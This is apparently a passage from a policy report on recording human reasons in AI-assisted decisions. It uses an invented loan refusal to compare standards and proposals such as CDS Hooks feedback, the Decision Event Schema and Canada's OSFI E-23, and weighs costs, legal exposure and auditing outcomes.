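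HL7 has published the current official version, 2.0.1, for trial use. Version 3.0.0 is still a pre-release, and HL7's *Definitions for the CDSHooksFeedback logical model* shows that this version's feedback message also has no field for a reason for accepting. The pre-release does include an HL7 code list of reasons for not following advice. A shared list could reduce the differences that Wright and colleagues found between hospitals' menus. The standard allows extensions, so a hospital could add its own field for acceptance reasons, but other hospitals' software would not be able to interpret it.

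The message's purpose probably explains the omission. HL7 wants feedback to help services improve their advice, and a supplier learns more from "patient already takes a lower dose" than from a doctor's reasons for agreeing. Demand was once weak even for that kind of feedback. In *Hook-response*, Cardon (2019) asked HL7's online forum why services could not learn what users did with their suggestions. Another participant replied that a similar feature had been removed in 2018, reportedly because services did not use it. HL7 later added the present message. In *AcceptedSuggestion Enhancement Request*, Strickland (2021) then asked for more detail about acceptances, but the detail requested was which follow-up the doctor had chosen, not why she had agreed.

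### The Decision Event Schema

Solozobov designed the Decision Event Schema (DES) to combine the separate traces that models, rules and other systems leave. It stores each decision as one record with six groups of fields for the inputs, the logic, connections to other systems, the quality of the data and the prediction, human overrides, and times.

The override group is the most detailed of any format here. It records who intervened, their role and level of authority, what the system proposed, what the person decided instead, the reason, and how long the person took. Software can reject an override record that lacks a reason, but the reason can be free text, so "disagree" would pass.

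For an accepted recommendation, what DES requires depends on how the organisation labels the decision. If the bank labels the refused loan a "human decision", DES requires the officer's identity and her reason. If the bank labels it "model inference" with no override, the record is valid without either. The "hybrid" label, for decisions that combine models and rules, does not require her reason either. A bank could save its officers time by choosing a label that requires no input from them, but it would then have trouble telling a regulator that a person had decided the case, because its own record would label the decision differently.

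The schema is also unclear about confirmations. Its list of override types includes "approval", which suggests that a bank could record the officer's click as an override, making her reason compulsory. But another field in the same group records what the person decided "instead", which makes no sense if she agreed. Two banks could read these fields differently and produce records that can't be compared.

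DES comes in three *evidence tiers*, which let an organisation keep less about routine decisions:

| Tier | Estimated size | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| Lightweight | 200–500 bytes | Identifier, type of decision, result, time, whether an override occurred |
| Sampled | 2–5 kilobytes | The above, plus inputs and a shortened account of the logic |
| Full | 5–20 kilobytes | All six groups of fields |

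The rules on reasons apply in every tier, so even a lightweight record of a human decision needs a reason. The tiers mainly suit systems that make thousands of decisions a second. A bank with a few hundred applications a day could easily store a full record for each one.

DES also helps by sealing each record when the decision is made. Anything the bank learns later goes into a linked record, separate from the officer's original reasons.

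Anyone can download the schema, but Solozobov reports no organisation that uses it, and its speed figures are estimates based on tests of other systems. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) builds on DES for groups of AI agents and finds, through theory rather than a trial, that no single log there captures the whole decision. Solozobov concedes that DES shows whether an override occurred but not whether the person had the time, information and attention to oversee the system properly. A very short response time may indicate that the person approved a recommendation without properly reviewing it, but DES measures response time only for overrides.

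### Proposals about the person's part

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), argues that logs of inputs, outputs and errors miss many failures in work that people and AI systems share. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) proposes recording six things:

- when authority passes between the person and the system
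- the system's declared role and the role it plays in practice
- the points at which a person exercises oversight
- how the two correct misunderstandings
- signs of what an answer is based on
- who owns the final decision

The comparison of roles would help the bank. Its policy may describe the credit model as an adviser, but if officers confirm every recommendation within seconds, the model is in practice making the decisions. None of the six items is designed specifically to record a person's reasons, though an organisation could record some at an oversight point. The paper applies the schema to an invented hiring process and to *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian case about an airline chatbot that gave a passenger wrong information about a refund. It presents the schema as an interpretation of Article 12, which is ambitious because the article focuses on the system.

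The proposal that addresses reasons most directly is a comment on the Futurium forum. In June 2026, Mototsugu Shiraki replied to *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval* with a structure of four elements: Concept, Intent, Boundary and Rationale. In the loan case, these elements might contain the following.

| Element | What it records | An entry for the loan |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | The question, stated independently of the AI's answer | Whether to lend this man 20,000 euros |
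| Intent | What the person wanted to protect or achieve | Avoid a loan that he could not repay from secure income |
| Boundary | What the person was allowed to do, and whether the action was still reversible | Lend at up to 15%, offer less or refuse; no letter sent yet |
| Rationale | The alternatives, the parts of the AI's output that the person accepted or changed, and the remaining doubts | Accepted the concern about debts, ignored the missed payment, unsure about the overtime |

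The Rationale applies equally to agreement and disagreement. It also lets an officer accept a recommendation while rejecting one of the grounds for it, which a single "accept" button would not record. Shiraki's argument for Intent is less convincing. Stating an intent is supposed to make it harder to rewrite the rationale later to match the outcome, but someone could rewrite both. Recording both at the time of the decision and sealing them would prevent that, whatever headings the record used. Shiraki does not define machine-readable fields or report any use of the structure. Thokozile Phiri, who started the discussion, later announced a separate Decision Context Record, also intended for reconstructing AI-assisted decisions.

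Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *From Consumption to Reflection*, propose an *Auditable Reasoning Trace* for people who work with language models. It links four things with times: how the user framed the question, what the model answered, the steps the user took to reflect on that answer, and the user's final judgement. For high-stakes work, the software would ask about five matters before or after the decision:

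1. Is the user under stress or time pressure, or keen to get a quick answer?
2. What evidence would prove this interpretation wrong?
3. Would the judgement change after 15 minutes, or tomorrow?
4. Would the user stand by the reasoning if a colleague reviewed it?
5. What outcome does the user expect, and did it happen 30 days later?

The questions apply whether or not the user agrees with the model, so the trace could record reasons for accepting a recommendation. The second question suits lending particularly well, because an officer who answered "a contract that guarantees the overtime" would be telling the applicant what to send. The fifth does not suit a refusal, since a bank never finds out whether someone it turned away would have repaid. Officers may also be reluctant to answer "yes, I was rushing" to the first question if the applicant's lawyer could later read it.

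Rosenbacke and colleagues say the trace would help detect users who merely click through the questions. They acknowledge that the approach needs large-scale testing and have so far only proposed pilot studies. Until someone runs them, there is no evidence that people would answer these questions better than the students who wrote "worth adding" in Tao and colleagues' experiment.

### What the formats would hold

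Many other designs exist, and some look more official than they are. *OMP Domain Profile* (Adebayo, Apalowo and Makanjuola, 2026) describes a logging scheme for Article 12, with extra fields for an audit trace. The document carries the name of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's technical standards, but it is an individual Internet-Draft, marked as work in progress. Anyone can submit one, and submission does not make it a standard. Software suppliers are building formats too. *Traccia* (2026) describes a platform whose review step stores the approval, the reviewer's identity and any comments. An officer could enter her reasons as a comment or leave the comment blank.

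| Format | Who is behind it | Status and use | Reason for overriding the AI | Reason for accepting its advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSA statement of reasons | European Union | Law; platforms submit statements daily | None required if the content stays up | The platform's reason for the restriction, not the moderator's reason for trusting a flag |
| CDS Hooks feedback | HL7 | Published for trial use | Optional | No field |
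| Decision Event Schema | Solozobov | Proposal; no reported use | Compulsory | Compulsory only for a "human decision" |
| Interaction-trace schema | An ICML 2026 paper | Proposal; two illustrations | No dedicated item | No dedicated item |
| Concept, Intent, Boundary, Rationale | Shiraki | Forum comment; no reported use | Yes | Yes, including which parts of the advice the person accepted |
| Auditable Reasoning Trace | Rosenbacke and colleagues | Proposal; pilots not yet run | Yes | Yes |

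Standards therefore do record some human reasons in decisions involving AI. CDS Hooks has a standard field for a doctor's reasons for rejecting advice, and the DSA requires reasons for decisions that software often helps to make. But neither has a field for why a person agreed with a recommendation. The proposals to record this have no official standing. Official European standards for the AI Act are in preparation, but Mahale found that the EU had not yet listed any in its Official Journal.

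### The loan refusal, written down

Suppose the bank had combined the useful parts of these formats into one form before the man applied. The officer has to enter a first judgement before she sees the score. She then gives her reasons, whether or not she agrees with the recommendation, and says what she has not checked. The software fills in everything it can and seals the record when she confirms. Because of the extra typing, she finishes at 10:09 instead of 10:06.

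Her thoughts and the new figures are invented. The man takes home 2,400 euros a month, of which 800 is overtime. He already repays 450 euros a month on other debts, and the new loan would add 396. Under the bank's lending guide, repayments should normally stay below 45% of secure income.

| Entry | What the record holds | Who supplies it | How someone could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | 20,000 euros over five years | Software | Application form |
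| Decision-maker | Officer 212, who may lend at up to 15% | Software | Staff records |
| Why a person decided | The estimate is above the 12% limit but within her authority | Software | Lending policy |
| Material opened | Application summary at 10:02 and payslip at 10:03; nothing else | Software | Document server's log; **nobody can verify that she read them** |
| First judgement at 10:04, score hidden | "Against 20,000. A third of the pay is overtime. Would consider 12,000." | Officer | Log, for the time; **nobody can verify that this was her real view** |
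| AI recommendation, shown at 10:05 | Refuse; 14%; model version; debts, missed payment, new job | Software | Running the same model again |
| Decision at 10:09 | Refused; no smaller loan offered | Software | Refusal letter |
| Reasons for agreeing | "Overtime may stop. Without it he has 1,600 a month, and repayments of 846 would take 53%. Our guide is 45%." | Officer | Payslip, credit file and guide, for the figures; **nobody can verify that she acted on them** |
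| Weight given to the recommendation | "Would have refused 20,000 without the score. It put me off offering 12,000." | Officer | **Nobody can verify this** |
| Parts of the recommendation set aside | "Missed payment. Only one, so I ignored it." | Officer | Credit file, for the number; **nobody can verify that she ignored it** |
| Not checked | "His contract, earlier payslips, the model's known weaknesses, a score for 12,000." | Officer | Logs, for documents not opened and scores not run |
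| What the refusal does not establish | "That he can't afford 12,000." | Officer | Comparing it with her reasons |
| What would change the result | "Proof that the overtime is guaranteed." | Officer | A review, if he sends the proof |
| Whether anyone can repeat the decision | The score, yes; the officer's judgement, no | Software, from standard text | Running the model again, for the score |
| Route of challenge | Write to the reviews desk within 60 days. A different officer will decide. Send your contract, correct any debt shown wrongly, or ask for a smaller loan. | Software for the address and deadline; officer for the grounds | Complaints procedure |

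This record is much more useful to the man than a letter listing three factors would be. If his contract guarantees the overtime, his secure income is 2,400 euros and the repayments would take only 35% of it. He could then send the contract to the reviews desk and argue that the officer's main reason was mistaken.

The record also shows a possible error that the refusal letter would not. On the same terms, a loan of 12,000 euros would cost about 238 euros a month. With his other debts, he would be repaying 688 euros, or 43% of his basic pay, which is within the bank's guide. The officer had considered that loan before she saw the score, then dropped the idea because of the model's estimate for 20,000. Nobody had run the model for the smaller amount. A reviewer could find this by comparing her first judgement with the entries on how much weight she gave the score and what she did not check.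 Without those entries, the refusal of 20,000 would look sound and the reviewer would probably not look further.

In the route of challenge, software can insert the address and deadline because they are the same for everyone. The grounds come from this case because standard grounds would be as uninformative as the template text in Brandes's example records.

The entries marked "Software" still depend on how the bank sets up its systems. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a company that installed logging for its AI software partly to prepare for Article 12. The logs could trace each call to a model, but identified only the customer organisation using the software, not the individual who oversaw the result. If the bank's supplier logged calls the same way, the log would show that the bank confirmed the refusal but would not identify officer 212.

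DES could store most of this record. The bank would label the refusal a human decision and link it to the first judgement, stored as an earlier decision. The schema has no dedicated fields for what the officer did not check, what the refusal does not establish or how to challenge it. The bank would have to add its own, and another bank might name them differently.

Neither DES nor the other formats would make the entries in bold verifiable. Software can be easier to check. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents*, built a diagnostic system that logs each question it answers, the patient data it used, the probability it gave each option and the rule that turned those probabilities into an action. They could remove a test result, run the case again and see whether the diagnosis changed. When they left out two blood tests for pancreatitis, accuracy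 on patients with that disease fell by 54 percentage points.

The equivalent test for the officer would be to remove the 14% and have her decide again, but she has already seen it, so her first judgement is the nearest substitute. It supports her statement that she would have refused 20,000 euros anyway. It also fits her statement that the score put her off offering 12,000, but she might equally have dropped that idea because she was in a hurry, and the record would be the same.

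## Who would assemble the record, what it would cost and whether it is worth keeping

Software supplied about half of the entries in the completed loan record, but few banks write all their own software. Suppose this bank licenses its credit model from one company and the software for the officer's screen from another, and buys data on applicants' debts from a credit bureau. Four organisations and one employee then each hold part of the evidence about a single refusal, and somebody has to assemble it.

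In *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, a November 2026 analysis for the privacy association IAPP, Jankov and Piernot argue that a company with a duty to explain a decision frequently lacks the evidence to do so. One of their examples is a lender that declines an application because of an AI-assisted credit score. They think EU law is getting better at settling which company bears the duty. Reconstructing the decision is harder, because different companies often control the models, data, business rules and human steps that led to it.

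### Who holds what after nine months

| Party | What it holds about the refusal | What it files this under | What may be gone after nine months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model supplier | The model version, its settings and its known weaknesses | A request number | The old version, if the supplier has replaced it |
| Credit bureau | The man's debts and missed payment as they stood that day | An enquiry reference | That day's figures, if the bureau keeps only current ones |
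| Bank | The application, payslip, 12% limit, officer's authority and letter | An application number | Earlier versions of the policy and the staff list |
| Workflow vendor | The screen layout, the clicks and the documents opened | A session number | Detailed logs and old layouts |
| Officer | Her reasons and what she noticed | Nothing | Most of it, and she may have left the bank |

According to Jankov and Piernot, companies often log an AI service's inputs and outputs, but not the model version, settings, thresholds or later processing behind a particular result. This bank did log the version, so it can recompute the 14% as long as the old model still exists. If the supplier runs the model on its own servers and has since replaced it, nobody can run the logged version, and the bank can't recompute the figure.

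Researchers lose records in this way too. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) used GPT-4o, an older OpenAI language model, to sort 1,200 questions to the British prime minister into 21 policy topics. Yorke ran the experiment in April 2026 with 17 set-ups, but the raw outputs were lost along with the cloud environment that stored them, and usable labels and scores survived for only eight set-ups. Yorke repeated one set-up in September but had called the model by a general name rather than a dated version, so differences from April could have come from the settings or from changes over time. Across five identical runs in September, about 5% of the questions changed topic at least once. A bank that used a generative model to summarise payslips might therefore be unable to reproduce the summary its officer read, even with the right version of the model.

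Joining the surviving pieces requires a common identifier. The bank would do better to create a separate decision number at 10:02 than to use the application number, because one application can lead to several decisions, such as a refusal, a review and a later offer of a smaller loan. The bank would send the decision number with every request to the model supplier, the bureau and the workflow vendor, and each would have to store it with their own records. Matching records by time would be less reliable, because if the bank takes 400 decisions in an eight-hour day, its officers confirm three or four every four minutes on average.

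The bank would have to assemble the record, because only it deals with all the other parties and it usually bears the duty to explain. Its contracts determine how well it can do this. *Deploying AI in financial services in the UK*, by the law firm Kennedys, advises British financial firms to secure audit rights and access to suppliers' data and models. A right to inspect a supplier's logs is of little use if the supplier deletes them after thirty days, so the contract would also have to specify what the supplier must keep, under which number and for how long.

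The workflow vendor may be better placed than the bank to create a common format. It controls the officer's screen and sells the same product to many lenders, so a single update could give them all the same fields. But portable records would make it easier for a bank to switch to a competing vendor, which the current vendor presumably does not want.

### What nobody can add later

The bank can leave some parts of the record until there is a complaint. The model's test results, the lending policy and the officer's authority do not depend on what happened between 10:02 and 10:06, so the bank can add them to the file nine months later if someone has kept dated copies. If the policy is on an internal web page that staff overwrite with each change, the old version is lost.

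The bank has to record the officer's reasons and the screen she saw at the time of her decision. The order of the three factors, the size at which the 14% was displayed and the number of clicks needed to reach the payslip could all have affected what she decided. The bank could save a screenshot of each screen, which would be easy to read but would copy more personal data than most disputes need. It could instead record the layout version and the values displayed, then rebuild the screen on request. This is tidier, but it works only if the vendor keeps every layout it has ever used.

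Another fact about that morning is whether she could still change her mind. If the software sends refusal letters immediately, her decision took effect at 10:06. If it sends them all at six in the evening, she had nearly eight hours to withdraw the refusal. The dispatch log would show when the letter left, but not whether her screen had a button for withdrawing a refusal or whether her access rights let her use it. The bank can record both facts cheaply when she confirms the decision, but they may be impossible to establish after a few software updates.

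### Three minutes a file

Completing the record took the officer three extra minutes. Across the bank's 400 daily decisions, that would add 20 staff hours a day. The reviews themselves, at four minutes each, take just under 27 hours, so full records would increase the officers' work by three quarters. If an hour of an officer's time costs 40 euros, the bank would pay an extra 800 euros a day, or two euros an application. Storage would add little to the cost, since 400 of the largest records in Solozobov's scheme would take up eight megabytes. This estimate excludes connecting the suppliers' systems and paying anyone to read the records.

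Two euros is little to spend on a decision about 20,000 euros, but no one outside the bank will ever read most of the records. If four of the day's 400 applicants eventually complain, the bank will have spent five staff hours on records for each one it has to open because of a complaint.

The three-minute figure is an assumption. In Tao and colleagues' experiment, students who had to give reasons typically took about five minutes to make and explain eight decisions, or less than 40 seconds each. At that pace, 400 short reasons would take about four hours, though many of the students' reasons were close to useless.

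The records might pay for themselves through better decisions. If a default costs the bank 10,000 euros, preventing one covers the cost of twelve and a half days of record-keeping, or 5,000 decisions. Preventing that many defaults should be easy if giving reasons improves loan officers' judgement as much as it improved the students'. A bank could test this by requiring reasons from half of its officers for several months, although it would have to wait for loans to default to see the full effect.

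It could also limit full records to certain decisions. Suppose 60 of the 400 applicants have an estimate between 12% and 15%, and officers depart from the recommendation in 20 cases.

| Decisions with a full record | Records a day | Staff time | What the bank would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 400 | 20 hours | No decision |
| Estimates of 12% to 15% | 60 | 3 hours | Bad decisions on applicants the model rates as clearly safe or clearly risky |
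| Overrides only | 20 | 1 hour | Every accepted recommendation, including this refusal |
| A random 5% | 20 | 1 hour | The reasons behind about 19 in 20 complaints |
| Estimates of 12% to 15%, and a random 5% of the rest | 77 | Just under 4 hours | Most decisions outside that range |

A random sample is good at catching a repeated fault. If officers misread the same line of a payslip in one file out of 200, that happens twice a day, or 40 times in a month of 20 working days. A 5% sample has an 87% chance of including at least one of those files, and an attentive reviewer might spot the mistake. But the applicant's own file has only a 5% chance of containing any reasons.

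Choosing cases by their stakes requires deciding whose stakes count. A loan of 20,000 euros may be routine for the bank but the largest debt of the applicant's life.

Letting the software choose which decisions need a record is riskier than it looks. Yorke applied one review rule to all eight surviving set-ups, flagging any answer with a confidence score below 0.99. The rule flagged between 0.9% and 41% of answers, depending on the set-up, although the set-ups were about equally accurate. At 400 loan decisions a day, that would mean between 4 and 164 records, or between twelve minutes and more than eight hours of typing. The scores came from a crude method that sometimes measured the model's confidence before it had reached its answer, so a default estimate would probably work better. A bank should still check how many cases its own rule flags, and which ones.

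Selecting only the cases where several models disagree would also miss any error that all the models make. All eight set-ups gave the same answer on 191 questions for which human coders had chosen a different topic, and if the coders were right, those shared answers were all errors.

### Why an organisation might not want the record

Besides the cost, a deterrent to keeping the record is that a written reason can become evidence against whoever wrote it. In a 2017 case about an accountancy exam, the EU Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments are the candidate's personal data. By the same logic, the officer's note about overtime is probably the loan applicant's data, and he could ask for a copy without suing. In an American lawsuit, his lawyers could demand it during *discovery*, when each side obtains documents from the other.

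A standard format would make such demands more productive. At 400 decisions a day, the bank would have about 100,000 records after a year. With every reason in the same field, an opposing lawyer could count how many officers had typed "agree with score", which is much harder to do by searching scattered case notes.

It is less clear how much this fear reduces what people write. Some of the best evidence comes from British government rather than banking. Hazell, Worthy and Glover of University College London reported in 2010 that they had found little sign that the Freedom of Information Act made officials record less. Two years later, a committee of MPs heard strong claims on both sides and could not be certain who was right. Banks may be more cautious than civil servants because they face lawsuits for money. But keeping no records is also a risk for them, as Uber found in Amsterdam.

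The officer has reasons to be wary of the record. Her first judgements, timings and changes of mind would let a manager rank her against her colleagues, and her written reasons would make it easy to blame her if she followed a bad recommendation. Madeleine Clare Elish, a researcher on technology and society, uses the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame for a system she had little control over. Labour law can also slow adoption. In Germany, works councils, which represent employees, have a say over technical systems that can monitor staff, so a bank operating in several countries might have to leave the timings out of its German records.

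Organisations sometimes overstate data protection law as a reason not to keep these records. The GDPR requires them to keep no more personal data than they need and to delete it when the need ends, but a bank that must answer complaints has a good reason to keep some record of why it refused people. Free text is the main difficulty. An officer who writes "on sick leave, so the overtime may stop" has recorded information about the applicant's health, which the GDPR protects more strictly. Short entries, a deletion date and training on what to leave out would help.

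The lack of demand is better documented than the other deterrents. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that most participants at its February 2026 meetings with regulated firms saw no need yet for detailed AI-specific rules or guidance. Firms have an obvious motive to tell a regulator this, and their answers were about rules in general, not a format for recording reasons. However, TheCityUK's *FCA review into the long-term impact of AI in retail financial services*, a trade body's submission, reports that members want clarity on how existing rules apply where supply chains are complex and technology providers are unregulated. Some would welcome non-binding examples.

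Financial regulators have not pressed for a format. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has long said it will not introduce AI-specific regulation. In October 2026 it published examples of good and poor practice, and LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026), which carries an analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins, advises firms to be ready to show how they meet the FCA's expectations. In the United States, the two main regulators of brokers had set no AI-specific record-retention rules by summer 2026, according to a panel of lawyers, compliance executives and technology suppliers described in PYMNTS's *AI Recordkeeping Raises Compliance Questions for Financial Services Firms* (2026). The panellists said existing rules generally apply whether a person or an AI system did the work. Firms in both countries therefore need evidence, but they can decide for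 themselves what form it takes.

### Who should answer for the decision

Several proposals in the previous section, such as Shiraki's, would have people record their reasons each time they act on AI advice. Some critics doubt that the person giving those reasons is much of a safeguard.

The best-known version of this argument is a 2022 paper by Ben Green of the University of Michigan, *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. Green examined 41 policies that rely on people to oversee such algorithms and found two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people cannot do what the policies expect of them. Second, the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable, which lets agencies and suppliers avoid responsibility for the harm. Yorke reads Green more mildly, as saying that these policies often assume reviewers have abilities that still lack empirical support.

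Green would replace human oversight with *institutional oversight* as the main way of regulating government algorithms. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for the task at all and show evidence that any human oversight it plans would work. The public would then review the justification through a democratic process and approve or reject it. The proposal concerns public agencies. A private bank's credit model would not go through public review, but a regulator or the bank's board could demand the same evidence.

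On this view, a field for the officer's reasons could make matters worse, because thousands of well-written entries would suggest careful review even if officers almost never caught the model's mistakes. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) similarly warns that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, when people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means. Yet Green's proposal also creates a use for such records. An agency that has to prove its reviewers catch errors needs to know what they noticed in real cases, and checking a sample of their reasons against the files would help to show that.

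Executives from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities, have criticised human review on narrower grounds. They consider human oversight of individual outputs an inadequate way to manage the risks of generative AI, according to *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, a May 2026 article in the trade publication *Risk.net*. In their view, firms should instead make someone responsible for the integrity of the whole process, as firms did before generative AI.

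In June, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said that relying on a "human in the loop" for everything AI agents do was unlikely to be realistic, as Seers (2026) reported for Reuters. She was talking about software that trades or makes payments by itself. She also suggested that "more sophisticated governance and accountability frameworks" might be necessary, in a passage quoted by the law firm Burges Salmon.

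Neither statement is about a loan officer who reads one file at a time, or calls for removing her. The FSB's own consultation report, also from June, still includes human oversight. Orrick's *Financial Stability Board publishes report on ‘sound’ AI practices for financial institutions* (2026) lists it among the report's twelve practices, along with board oversight, data governance and explainability. The practices are not binding, and the FSB (2026) took comments on the report until 22 July. Skadden's *The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) describes them as focused on governance, accountability, documentation and managing risk over a system's whole life. The officials are best read as saying that checking individual outputs is not enough, which is compatible with recording some reviewers' reasons.

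Holding the institution responsible also has gaps. Under Britain's senior managers regime, named executives answer personally for parts of their firm. The full title of *BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, an opinion piece by the financial lawyer Rundle (2026), refers to an "accountability gap" in senior management exposed by AI. Rundle complains that the FCA's October findings do little to clarify what the regulator expects. An executive responsible for 100,000 loan decisions a year also needs some way to learn what happened in them.

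### What Canada will expect from 2027

In *Guideline E-23*, Canada's bank regulator, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), details the records it expects banks to keep. OSFI published the final version on 11 September 2025 (Blakes, *OSFI Releases Final Guideline E-23 for Model Risk Management*). The guideline takes effect on 1 May 2027 and covers all federally regulated banks, insurers, and trust and loan companies. Quebec's financial regulator has its own AI guideline, which takes effect the same day (Décary-Kostiw, Morisset and Godbout, 2026, *Quebec’s AMF Issues Guideline on the Use of AI for Financial Institutions*).

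The federal guideline lists the minimum information for each model. Six items apply to every model the bank identifies, including its name, owner, developer and risk rating. Eleven more apply if the model's risk is more than negligible, including the version, the date it went into use, approved uses, data sources, limitations and the next review date. A Canadian bank with this inventory could quickly find out which version produced a 14% estimate and what its known weaknesses were.

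All seventeen items describe the model. The guideline calls the loan officer a "model user", someone who relies on a model's output to inform a business decision, but it has no item for why she relied on it in a particular case. Elsewhere, it requires the people responsible to justify using a model if the bank approves it with known weaknesses and has no measures to compensate for them. OSFI also lists "excessive overrides" as a possible reason to retire a model, so banks will have a motive to count how often officers reject its advice. The count would be more useful alongside the officers' reasons, since overrides justify replacing the model only if the model was at fault.

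OSFI is stricter about suppliers. During the consultation, firms asked what to do about vendors that refuse to share enough documentation. In the letter published with the final text of *Guideline E-23*, OSFI replied that it had made no allowance for such vendors and that each institution must make sure it gets what it needs. It also declined to give banks a grace period in which they could use updated outside models before checking the updates, although a bank can allow limited exceptions. McCarthy Tétrault's *OSFI E-23 Guideline and Its Impact on Financial Institutions* (2026) expects the guideline to add complexity to supplier contracts that are already complicated.

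From May 2027, a Canadian bank should be able to collect much of the model supplier's part of a loan record. But this guideline would not prevent the bank's officer from confirming the refusal with just a click.

### Checking outcomes instead

If reasons are expensive to record and not always reliable, a bank might audit outcomes instead of asking its officers to explain their decisions. Gaube and colleagues distinguish several layers of oversight. In real-time oversight, a person corrects or stops single outputs. In systemic oversight, people review data from many cases, often over days or weeks, and then retrain the system or change how staff use it. A third layer checks compliance with laws and contracts. Auditing outcomes belongs mainly to the systemic layer, and its purpose is to prevent future harm.

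Such an audit would use data the bank already has. Suppose officers approved 1,000 loans that the model had given a 12% to 15% chance of default. The model predicted 135 defaults, but only 90 borrowers defaulted. Either the officers are good at picking the safer applicants in that range or the model overestimates the risk, and comparing these loans with others the model scored could help show which. An audit can also show whether officers refuse one group more often than another with similar finances. No single officer's reasons would reveal that pattern, as the Kentucky bail decisions showed.

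When a lender refuses a loan, there are no repayments to audit. The lender can use data on similar borrowers to estimate what would have happened, or it can lend to a few randomly chosen applicants whom it would normally refuse and accept some losses in return for the information.

Good totals can also hide very different treatment of individuals. Yorke's eight set-ups each matched the human coders on between 68% and 70% of the questions, but for 24% of the questions they did not all assign the same topic. Two credit models could similarly have the same overall accuracy and refuse the same number of people, yet refuse different people. An auditor would rate them equally good, but an applicant whom only one model would refuse might reasonably ask why the bank had chosen that one.

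An audit showing that 90% of the bank's refusals were sound would not settle whether his was among the other 10%. He also would not learn from it that he should send his employment contract, because it would not mention overtime. Outcome audits could replace individual reasons for much of what the bank, its board and its regulator need, but not for a person contesting one decision. If he were claiming discrimination, however, he might want the audit more than the officer's note.

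A fresh review is the more serious alternative to a record of reasons. If four applicants complain each day and a different officer spends half an hour on each file, the reviews take two hours a day, compared with 20 hours for recording every decision. The new officer can ask about the overtime and consider a smaller loan without knowing what her colleague thought. Most refused applicants probably want this kind of review. However, it does not help a man who has since borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate and wants to know whether the bank treated him properly the first time. The second officer may also defer to the 14%, as the first one did.

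The bank could review every complaint afresh and keep full records only of decisions where the model's estimate was between 12% and 15%. On these figures, that would take five hours a day, a quarter of the time needed to record everything, and this applicant's file would contain the officer's reasons. If the model put another applicant at 11% and an officer refused her anyway, she would get the review but no account of why the bank had turned her down.
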